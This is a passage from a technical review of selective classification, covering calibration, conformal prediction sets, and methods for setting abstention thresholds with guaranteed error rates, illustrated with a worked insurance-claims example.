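Rabanser and Papernot tested the main terms separately, averaging over five training runs. In a synthetic dataset of two crescent-shaped classes, the gap grew when they added noise that made the classes overlap, and shrank when they replaced a straight-line classifier with a small neural network. Larger networks came closer to the bound on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and StanfordCars (196 kinds of car). Accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images that human labellers disagreed about. The gap widened when they blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images.

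They ran a smaller test on two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's language model, with multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The confidence score was the softmax probability of the first word or word fragment of the answer. The last column gives the gap averaged over all coverage levels. For the insurer, that average would be about 2.0 points.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average gap |
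|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 11.4 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | MMLU | 59.6% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | MMLU | 74.5% | 8.2 points |

The smaller model's average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 31.6 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference to label noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions with clear answers that models find hard, which would mix the effect of label noise with that of model capacity.

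### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated score can be useless for ranking. The insurer's program is right on 91.1% of claims. If it gave every claim a score of 91.1%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not help the insurer choose which claims to review.

A badly calibrated score can also rank claims well, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the program gave bands A to E scores of 99.9%, 99%, 97%, 93% and 80%, and the insurer replaced these with the true rates after checking past claims. The new scores would be calibrated, but the program would still reject the same claims first. Any monotone rescaling, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores, also leaves the order of rejection unchanged if it creates no new ties.

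Calibration matters when a rule uses the score as a probability. With reviews at £15 and errors at £100, the program should answer at 85% confidence or more under Chow's rule. With the original scores, it would answer band D, which it scored at 93%, when it should abstain, and the total cost would rise from £5,900 to £6,400. A limit on the risk of each claim would fail in the same way. If the insurer instead chooses the threshold by counting errors on past claims, it doesn't need calibrated scores.

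The most common calibration method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. This can change the order of cases by confidence when there are three or more classes, but never when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two cases whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their confidence scores are 57.6% and 51.2%. At T = 3 they are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second case now ranks higher.

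Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases can only change places at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, because two cases that change places once, at any temperature between 1 and 3, will be in the opposite order at 3. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of all three networks they tested but left the gap largely unchanged. They also cite earlier studies that found small improvements in ranking.

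Some calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives the same value to all scores within a range, which removes any ranking among those cases. If the insurer's band C contained scores from 86% to 94%, merging them may have discarded useful information. Rabanser and Papernot cite Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that binning consistently harmed selective classification, as did methods that rescale the logits of each class differently.

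Calibrating groups of cases separately can, in principle, improve the ranking. In the earlier example, the program was right on 80% of its "covered" predictions at 90% confidence and on 90% of its "not covered" predictions at 80% confidence. Calibrating each class separately would correctly rank the "not covered" predictions first. A score that is calibrated within many overlapping groups is called multicalibrated. Rabanser and Papernot connect this with the practical test of training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can probably be improved.

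Rabanser and Papernot tried this with ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network. They trained it on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict its errors from its internal features. As training went on, the error predictor gained almost no advantage over the softmax score on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but a large one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, it gained almost no advantage over a deep ensemble or over self-adaptive training, a method that adjusts doubtful training labels and adds an "abstain" class. On StanfordCars, the ensemble was the only method over which it gained little advantage. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a classifier is "effectively oracle-optimal" when the error predictor cannot improve on it. That conclusion is too strong, because they plot only the change in the advantage since the start of training, and a better error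 predictor might find mistakes that this one missed.

### Do elaborate scores beat the softmax baseline?

For a few years, deep networks with built-in rejectors had the best reported results. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that these methods did well because they trained a better classifier, and that the rejection mechanism contributed little. For example, if a new training method cut the insurer's errors by a third in every band, the program would make about 19 errors at 80% coverage instead of 29, even though the ranking had not changed. The paper proposes ranking cases by the classifier's own class scores, and reports better results than with the dedicated rejection outputs.

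This is compatible with the large gains that Cortes and colleagues found, because they used simpler classifiers, where the risky cases can lie far from the boundary. A deep network is more flexible, so its own score may already reflect most of what a separate rejector could learn.

Other comparisons from the same period also favoured simple scores. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the large study by Jaeger and colleagues found that the highest softmax probability is often hard to beat. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure detection in medical image classification*, tested scores on medical images because they saw too little evidence that advanced methods could detect errors there. None of the scores they tested consistently outperformed the softmax baseline.

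The 2025 experiments by Rabanser and Papernot partly correct this picture by showing that other methods can beat a single network's softmax score, at least on the datasets they used. On CIFAR-100, they compared the softmax score with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble reduced the gap most, and self-adaptive training reduced it slightly. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and StanfordCars. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the smaller Gemma model also had a smaller gap than the single model.

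However, the ensemble had five networks and was compared with only one. The same amount of computing could instead go to a single larger network, which also reduced the gap in their experiments. An ensemble also changes the predictions themselves, so the objection by Feng and colleagues partly applies here. The gap adjusts for differences in overall accuracy, but it still reflects label noise and model capacity as well as ranking. A stricter test would keep one network's answers and use the other four only to rank them.

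For the insurer, the choice depends on how many errors a better score would prevent at the coverage it uses. If an ensemble cut the errors at 80% coverage from 29 to 24, it would save £500 per 1,000 claims, which the insurer could compare with the cost of running four more networks.

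## What do conformal prediction sets guarantee, and do they say when to abstain?

A network's softmax probabilities may be wrong for new cases, and a better score only makes this less likely. Conformal prediction takes the scores as they are, checks them on labelled cases, and returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The user picks an error level α, such as 10%, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the set coverage, which is different from coverage, the share of cases answered.

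### From scores to sets

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe it as a short procedure in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose the insurer has a second program that identifies the cause of water damage as a burst pipe, slow leak, roof leak or blocked drain.

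1. The insurer sets aside n past claims with known causes that played no part in training.
2. It gives each claim a score of 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the true cause. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new claim, it works out the same score for each of the four causes and returns every cause whose score is at or below the cut-off.

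With 19 calibration claims and an error level of 10%, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.35, 0.42, 0.52, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.93. The cutoff is then 0.74, so the set includes every cause with a probability of at least 26%. If the program gives a new claim 55% for a burst pipe, 30% for a slow leak, 10% for a roof leak and 5% for a blocked drain, the set is "burst pipe or slow leak". If it gives a burst pipe 90%, the set contains only that cause.

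### Why the set contains the true label

The proof requires only that the 19 calibration claims and the new claim are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition, which is slightly weaker than independence.

If the insurer knew the true cause of the new claim, it could work out the claim's score and would have 20 scores in all. If order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest (leaving ties aside). The set contains the true cause exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which means it is among the 18 smallest of all 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

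The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new case also takes up a rank. With 20 calibration claims, 90% of 20 is 18, but using the 18th smallest score would give coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula instead takes 90% of 21, which is 18.9, and rounds it up to 19. This gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%.

The argument does not depend on how good the program is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of labels, just large enough to reach the required set coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a method could also reach it by always returning every label. Sets can therefore meet the guarantee without being useful, and their usefulness depends on the score.

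### Good and bad calibration samples

The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new cases. Once the insurer has drawn its 19 claims and fixed the cut-off at 0.74, the actual set coverage is the share of all future claims whose true cause scores 0.74 or less. That share could be, for example, 80% or 95%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. If the cases are independent and no scores are tied, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the target error rate, and l is (n + 1)α rounded down. The distribution is the same for every model and population because the method uses only the ranks of the scores, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

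With 19 claims, the parameters are 18 and 2. Coverage averages 90%, but there is a 42% chance that the insurer's cut-off gives less than 90%, and about an 8% chance that it gives less than 80%. With 1,000 claims, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many for most purposes.

An insurer can guard against a bad sample by running the method at a stricter error level. Vovk's simplest formula subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the target error level, where n is the number of claims in the sample and δ is the accepted chance of a bad sample. With 1,000 claims and δ at 5%, the insurer would run the method at 6.1% to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage. Vovk's exact version, which uses the binomial distribution, allows a level of 8.4% for the same guarantee.

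### Why no method can promise 90% for every input

Even with a bigger calibration sample, the guarantee is still an average over cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25, as long as they are right for enough older patients.

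Lei and Wasserman, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and Vovk showed that no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible input, known as conditional coverage, without further assumptions. Vovk's result for classification shows that a method with conditional coverage at error level α must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, at almost any input that has no chance of recurring exactly. With ten digits and a 10% error level, the average set would contain at least nine digits.

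The reason is that past data can't rule out a very small group of claims that differ from the rest. Suppose a method leaves "blocked drain" out of its set more than 10% of the time for some group of claims. A second population could be identical except in a tiny part of that group, where every claim is a blocked drain. If that part is small enough, the insurer's past data almost certainly contain no claims from it, so they look the same for both populations. The method then leaves out "blocked drain" just as often in the second population, and so misses the correct label more than 10% of the time in the tiny part. To keep its guarantee for every population, a method can therefore leave out any given label at most 10% of the time for almost all claims. This result does not apply when inputs recur. If the claim form had only three yes/no boxes, for example, the insurer could calibrate separately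 for each of the eight combinations.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. One crude way is to use ranges that miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's error rate is at most 5%. But 99.5% ranges are much wider than 95% ranges, and the researchers proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to protect every group of that size. To get narrower ranges, a designer has to name the groups in advance or assume something about the population, for example that similar patients respond similarly.

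### Answering only when the set has one label

A common way to turn conformal sets into a reject option is to answer when the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. The error rate among those answers can exceed 10% even when the sets have 90% coverage.

Suppose a two-class program with a 90% coverage guarantee gives a single label for 500 of 1,000 cases and both labels for the other 500. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so if 100 sets miss the true label, all 100 are single-label sets. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but the program is wrong on 20% of the 500 cases where it gives a single label.

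In general, the single-label sets that are wrong are among the sets that miss, so:

α ≥ P(set misses) ≥ P(one label and wrong) = P(one label) × P(wrong, given one label)

Dividing by the share of single-label sets gives the bound:

selective risk ≤ α / P(one label)

This rule's joint error rate is the probability that the prediction set contains exactly one label and that label is wrong. Conformal prediction caps this rate at α, but it does not cap the selective risk.

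*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bound with an exact formula for two classes. A set with both labels always contains the true one and an empty set never does, so selective risk is (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets. The formula is exact when the method breaks ties at random and receives each true label before the next case. Earlier papers had applied it to a fixed calibration sample, where it is only approximate.

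Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest using this formula to estimate the error rate of a batch of new cases by counting the empty and single-label sets, which doesn't require knowing the cases' true labels. They call the estimate unbiased, but it assumes that exactly a share α of the sets omit the true label. With one fixed calibration sample, the actual share may be higher or lower, and adding new cases does not correct this.

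The table shows the rule applied to the insurer's first program, which sorts claims into "covered" and "not covered". It uses the 1,000 past claims as the calibration sample and assumes that new claims follow the same pattern.

| Error level | Label included if its probability is at least | Single-label sets | Errors among them | Selective risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
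| 2% | 10% | 650 | 14 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 3% | 20% | 800 | 29 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 900 | 49 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 1,000 | 89 | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 900 | 49 | 5.4% | 22.2% |

Selective risk is higher than the error level at 2%, 3% and 5%, but the excess is small because this program answers most claims.

The coverage and error figures are the same as those for the insurer's five bands because, with two classes and this score, the single-label rule is a confidence threshold. At the 5% level, for example, the program answers every claim with a confidence above 60%. Conformal prediction chose the threshold but did not improve the ranking of claims. It chose the threshold by counting misses among all claims, but the insurer may care about errors among answered ones.

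The insurer could lower α until α divided by the share of single-label sets fell below its target. But a lower α usually makes the sets larger, so that share falls too. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues on 1,055 chemicals, a nearest-neighbour method gave single-label sets to no more than about 40% of cases at any α. The insurer also loses the original guarantee if it picks α after seeing the results, because that guarantee applies to an α fixed beforehand. Other methods set the threshold to target selective risk directly.

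Another approach changes the score so that more sets contain only one label. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that trades off the number of single-label sets against average set size, at the same set coverage. Having more single-label sets lowers the bound on selective risk, because the same allowance of misses is spread over more answers, but selective risk can still exceed α.

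### Empty sets and large sets

In the last row of the table, the 100 claims in band E get an empty set because their more likely label has a probability of only 60%, and the cut-off requires 80%. These sets are empty only because the error level is lax, so they aren't a strong warning. The insurer allowed 200 misses, but the program would make only 89 mistakes if it answered every claim, so the method uses up part of the allowance by returning nothing for the least certain claims. At the 5% level, the same 100 claims get both labels.

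Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as novelty rejection, since no label fits, and a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection, since both do. Whether this is right depends on the score. In their experiment with the chemicals, the score was the distance to the nearest training example with the same label, so a case far from all the training examples did get an empty set. With softmax probabilities, the interpretation fails. The stained ceilings in band E are ambiguous, but they get an empty set at one level and both labels at another. The battery fire is novel, but if it lands in band A, it gets a single-label set and an automatic decision.

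With more than two classes, a large set can still be informative. If there are four possible causes, the set "burst pipe or slow leak" rules out two of them. But if there are only two classes and the set contains both, the claims handler learns only that the program has no answer.

### Separate cut-offs for groups and classes

An insurer can limit the error rate for each group it names, though no method can do this for every possible group. It calibrates a separate cut-off for each named group and applies it to that group's new claims. Vovk gives the example of a method with an overall error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Separate cut-offs would keep the error rate to at most 5% for both men and women.

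The same method works for classes, except that the insurer doesn't know the true class of a new claim, so it tests each label against that label's own cut-off. Class-wise calibration matters when one class is rare. If 950 of 1,000 claims are covered by the policy and 50 are not, sets that always contain "covered" and never "not covered" have a set coverage of 95% but miss every claim in the smaller class. With class-wise calibration at the 10% level, at least 45 of the sets for those 50 claims would contain "not covered", on average.

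But class-wise calibration does not fix the single-label rule. At the 10% level, the sets may also leave out "covered" for 95 of the 950 covered claims. If those 95 sets contain only "not covered", as do the sets for 45 claims that are truly not covered, the program refuses 140 customers, and 95 of them (68%) should have been paid. Class-wise calibration limits the error rate among claims that truly belong to a class, but a refused customer needs a limit on the error rate among claims that the program refuses.

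Both repairs need more data, because every group needs its own calibration sample. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores, and the method has to return every label. For a cut-off to exist, a group therefore needs at least 9 cases for an error level of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. Even with 19 cases, a group has a one-in-twelve chance of coverage below 80% when the target is 90%. By the rule of thumb of 1,000 cases per group, an insurer with ten regions would need 10,000 labelled claims.

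### Showing the set to a person

If the program passes a claim to a handler, it could pass on the set too. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested whether sets help people, with 450 paid participants recruited online. The three tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of help, told participants what it was, and let them choose a label that wasn't shown.

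| Task | Set coverage | Average size of conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations between participants, and all six are statistically significant. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three labels. When the researchers gave a new group larger sets, with an average of 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9%. People with conformal sets were significantly faster than the others only on the names task.

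This is good evidence that a set of varying size is better than a fixed list of three, but weaker evidence for showing sets on rejected cases. In a comparison Cresswell and colleagues had not planned in advance, conformal sets helped most when they held a single label, which are the cases a program with a reject option would answer itself. Sets tended to help on harder cases too, but less. On the emotion and names tasks, the model's top answer was also more accurate than the people who saw its sets (67.2% against 59.1% for emotions), so letting the model decide every case would have produced fewer errors. For several kinds of object the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with sets did worse than people without help.

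In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez studied whether people should be allowed to choose labels outside the prediction set. They computed every set that a conformal method could produce for each image with their classifier and calibration data, and had people label the images using those sets. People chose the correct label more often with smaller sets. They also did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any label, presumably because they often chose a label outside the set when the correct one was in it.

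If people must choose from a prediction set, they can't be right when it lacks the true label, so their accuracy can't exceed the set's coverage. A handler who recognises a blocked drain at once would still have to choose between "burst pipe" and "slow leak" if the set contained only those two. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a person failing on a case that they would have got right alone. They designed a system that keeps such harm below a chosen rate, using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that can limit other kinds of loss. With data from two studies of human predictions, they found a trade-off between raising accuracy and limiting harm.

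The case for showing a set instead of abstaining is therefore strongest when there are many classes, the set is short, and the person may overrule it. A handler who sees "burst pipe or slow leak" knows to ask how long the stain has been there. A list of all four causes takes time to read and is no more informative than "no answer". A handler who trusts a short but wrong list may stop looking for the real cause.

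## How can a threshold be set so that errors among answered cases stay below a target?

Under a 5% cap on selective risk, the insurer's program answered 873 claims and got about 44 wrong, which is exactly 5%. That calculation treated the error rates in 1,000 past claims as the true rates, but they are only estimates. Because the estimated selective risk equals the cap, the true rate is about as likely to be above the cap as below it. The insurer therefore needs a margin, whose size depends on how many labelled claims it has and how many thresholds it tries.

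### Why a chosen threshold looks better than it is

Suppose the error rates in the five bands are the true ones, so that answering bands A to D has a selective risk of 5.4%. The insurer draws a fresh sample of 1,000 claims and picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among the sample's answered claims is 5% or less. In about 28% of such samples, bands A to D will pass by chance, and the insurer will choose a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the 5% cap.

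The harm here is small because there are only five thresholds and 5.4% is close to 5%. With hundreds of thresholds, there are hundreds of chances for an error rate to be low by luck, and the insurer always takes the lowest threshold that passes.

The usual repair is to compare the cap with an upper confidence bound instead of the sample error rate. If the program made k errors in m answers, the exact binomial bound b, named after Clopper and Pearson (1934), is the solution of:

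Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. With δ at 5%, any true rate above b would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. Gogulapati gives the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k, which a spreadsheet can compute. For bands A to C, with 29 errors in 800 answers, the bound is 4.9%.

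That is valid for one threshold chosen before anyone looked at the labels. If the insurer checks five thresholds and keeps the one it likes best, it has five chances to be misled and has to correct for them.

### A search with a guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the price by checking few thresholds. Their algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk, works on a classifier that is already trained:

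1. Sort the n calibration cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case and compute the upper bound on selective risk for the cases at or above it.
3. If the bound is below the target, move to a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise move to a higher one.
4. Keep halving the range, for about log₂ n steps in all.

With 1,000 cases, the search takes 10 steps. To keep the total chance of failure at 5%, each step uses a bound with a 0.5% chance of failure. The bound for the insurer's bands A to C is then 5.7%, so the insurer has to stop at band B, where the bound is 4.1%.

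Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using about 25,000 images for calibration and as many for testing. They set the chance of failure at 0.1% and ranked cases by the highest softmax probability. At 60% coverage, this score gave 10% errors, while a score based on how much the answer varies when parts of the network are switched off at random gave more than 20%. In the "top-5" task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

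| Network and task | Target | Coverage on test images | Error rate on answered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, top-1 | 5% | 42.8% | 4.5% |
| VGG-16, top-5 | 2% | 53.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, top-1 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50, top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |

These networks are now old, so their coverage figures are of historical interest. The small gap between target and result is still useful to know, because it shows that with 25,000 labelled images the algorithm needs a margin of only a few tenths of a percentage point. The bound also has to allow for the error rate on calibration images being too low an estimate. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was higher on test images than on calibration images in five of the six settings, by up to half a percentage point, although all six settings used the same split of the data and so are not independent. The test error never exceeded the bound.

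The proof has a gap because it treats the thresholds as fixed beforehand, although the labels determine which threshold the search tries next. The gap is harmless if selective risk always rises as the threshold falls. In that case, the first unsafe threshold that the search could wrongly accept belongs to a sequence of thresholds that does not depend on the sample, and the 10 steps cover that sequence. If selective risk sometimes falls as the threshold falls, the proof does not cover every threshold the search might reach. The method is still in use, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to programs that identify molecules from mass spectra.

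### Treating each threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats setting the threshold as a statistical testing problem. The designer lists some candidate thresholds before seeing any calibration labels, then uses the calibration data to test, for each one, the hypothesis that its selective risk is above the target. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the target. If it is small, the designer rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold as safe.

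If the true error rate for bands A to C were 5%, 800 answers would contain 29 or fewer errors about 4% of the time, so the p-value is about 4%. The p-value is at most 5% exactly when the 95% upper bound on the error rate is at most 5%.

The designer must then limit the chance of certifying even one unsafe threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of error equally among the tests, so with five thresholds and a 5% limit, each test uses a 1% significance level. Fixed sequence testing tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, uses the full 5% level for each, and stops at the first failure. The overall chance of error stays within 5% because certifying any unsafe threshold requires passing the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

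The insurer's figures come out as follows, with the 1,000 past claims as the calibration sample:

| Bands answered | Errors / answers | Upper bound, tested in order | Upper bound, budget split five ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 400 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| A and B | 14 / 650 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| A to C | 29 / 800 | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| A to D | 49 / 900 | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| A to E | 89 / 1,000 | 10.5% | 11.2% |

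If the insurer tests from the strictest threshold downward, it certifies A, then A and B, then A to C, and stops at D, so it may answer 80% of claims. If it splits the budget instead, A to C fails and coverage falls to 65%. With reviews at £15 and errors at £100, the lower coverage costs £750 more per 1,000 claims. The insurer cannot run both procedures and keep the better result, because that would be another choice made after looking at the labels.

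The 80% passes only narrowly, since one more error among the 800 answers would have pushed the bound to 5.1%. If the true rate in bands A to C is 3.6%, roughly half of all samples of this size would fail to certify them. With 2,000 claims in the same proportions, even the five-way split certifies A to C, with a bound of 4.9%.

Splitting the budget among many thresholds loosens the bounds. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes a version that treats every calibration score as a possible threshold and divides the budget by the number of scores. If each of the insurer's 1,000 claims had its own score, each test would get 0.005%, and the bound for bands A and B alone would rise to 5.3%. In their own experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing in order did much better than Bonferroni.

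Testing in order can fail at the start, because a very high threshold may accept too few cases to prove much. To certify a 5% error limit with 95% confidence, the first threshold needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors, or 93 with one error. If it has fewer, the test fails and the sequence ends, even if a later threshold would have passed. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. They also describe a version with several starting points, which divides the budget by the number of starting points instead of the number of thresholds.

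A designer can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers this as an alternative to Bonferroni. This method would not suit the insurer because, with half of its claims held back for the test, bands A to C would have about 14 errors in 400 answers, and the bound would be 5.4%.

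The count of tests has to include everything the designer chooses by looking at the labels. Gogulapati's correction therefore covered every combination of score, threshold and sample size. Checking two error limits did not increase the count, because both used the same upper bounds.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once. A threshold passes only if it passes for each limit, and adding limits requires no extra correction. The insurer can therefore cap the error rate among the claims it refuses, which class-wise conformal sets could not do. But this requires enough refusals in the calibration sample. If the program refused 100 of the calibration claims, the insurer could certify a 5% cap only if at most one of those refusals was wrong.

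### What 95% confidence promises

Suppose the scores were useless and the program was wrong on 6% of claims at every threshold, so that no threshold met the cap. Learn then Test would keep its guarantee by certifying a threshold in at most 5% of calibration samples, but every threshold it certified would break the cap.

So the 95% applies to the whole procedure, including the samples in which it certifies nothing, and does not mean that 95% of certified thresholds are safe. An insurer that tried four useless programs, failed to certify a threshold for any of them, and then succeeded with a fifth should be less than 95% confident that the fifth program's threshold is safe.

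The same example rules out a seemingly more natural guarantee, that an answered case has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Any rule that sometimes answers will, in some populations like this one, answer by luck, and each of those answers has a 6% chance of being wrong. Only a rule that never answers can satisfy the guarantee for every possible population.

### Limits that hold on average

Conformal risk control gives up the high-probability guarantee and limits the average loss instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present it as a generalisation of split conformal prediction, which is the special case where the loss is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The designer defines a loss between 0 and a maximum B, and picks the lowest threshold t at which:

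( total loss on the n calibration cases at t + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

To limit the joint error rate, the insurer counts a loss of 1 for each case that the program answers wrongly and 0 for any other case, including a rejected one. With a 3% cap, bands A to C pass, at (29 + 1) / 1,001, or 2.997%. Adding band D gives 50 / 1,001, or 5.0%, which fails. The insurer therefore answers only the claims in bands A to C, which are 80% of the total. Losses can also be measured in pounds, as long as no single loss can exceed B.

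The extra B stands for the new claim, whose outcome the insurer doesn't know. If the insurer knew it, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,001 claims was at most 3%. Because the claims are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new claim would then also be at most 3%. The insurer instead counts the new claim as an error, which can raise the threshold but never lower it. Since a higher threshold never adds wrong answers, the expected loss stays at or below 3%.

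For independent cases and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so little of the allowed error goes unused. With 1,000 claims, this lower bound is 0.2 points below the cap. The insurer's five bands are so coarse that moving the threshold by one band changes the loss by more than that, but a program with finer scores would come close to the cap.

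As with conformal prediction sets, the average is also taken over possible calibration samples, so a single insurer may draw an unlucky sample and exceed the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method with 1,000 calibration images to keep a program from missing more than 10% of polyp pixels, on average, in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images each.

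A cap on the joint error rate may also sound stronger to a customer than it is, because it limits wrong answers as a share of all claims, including unanswered ones. With the 3% cap, the insurer's selective risk is 3.6%. If the program answered only one claim in ten, the same cap would allow 30% of its answers to be wrong. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend capping risk per case received when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and per case released when only low-risk cases should be released.

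### Extending the method to selective risk

Selective risk does not fit the formula directly because it is a ratio. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, turns it into an average by giving each case this loss:

α if the program rejects the case

1 if it answers wrongly

0 if it answers correctly

The average of this loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α, because both conditions mean that the share of cases answered wrongly is at most α times the share answered. For the insurer's bands A to C and a 5% cap, the 200 rejected claims add 0.05 each, or 10 in total, and the 29 errors add 1 each. The average loss is therefore 39 / 1,000, or 3.9%, which is below the cap.

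But lowering the threshold can now either reduce or increase the loss. When the threshold falls past a case, the loss on that case goes from α to 0 if the answer is right and to 1 if it is wrong. Conformal risk control's proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss, so the proof fails at this step.

The failure can be severe. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) takes up a counterexample from the earlier paper in which every setting except the last has the same true error rate, which is above the target, and errors at different settings are independent. If the true rate is 20%, the target is 10% and there are 50 calibration cases, one bad setting has a 1.9% chance of appearing to meet the target. With 100 bad settings, the chance that at least one appears to meet it is about 85%, and the expected error rate is 17%. With 500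 calibration cases, the problem practically disappears. Real thresholds are also less prone to it, because neighbouring ones answer mostly the same cases and their errors rise and fall together.

Aldirawi and colleagues prove that the excess over the target is at most of the order of √(log m / n) for m thresholds and n cases, and that the conformal rule can't do better in general. This is too large to be a practical correction for small samples. For the insurer's five thresholds and 1,000 claims, the formula gives an excess of up to 4.1 points. If the insurer subtracted that from its 5% limit, none of its thresholds would pass.

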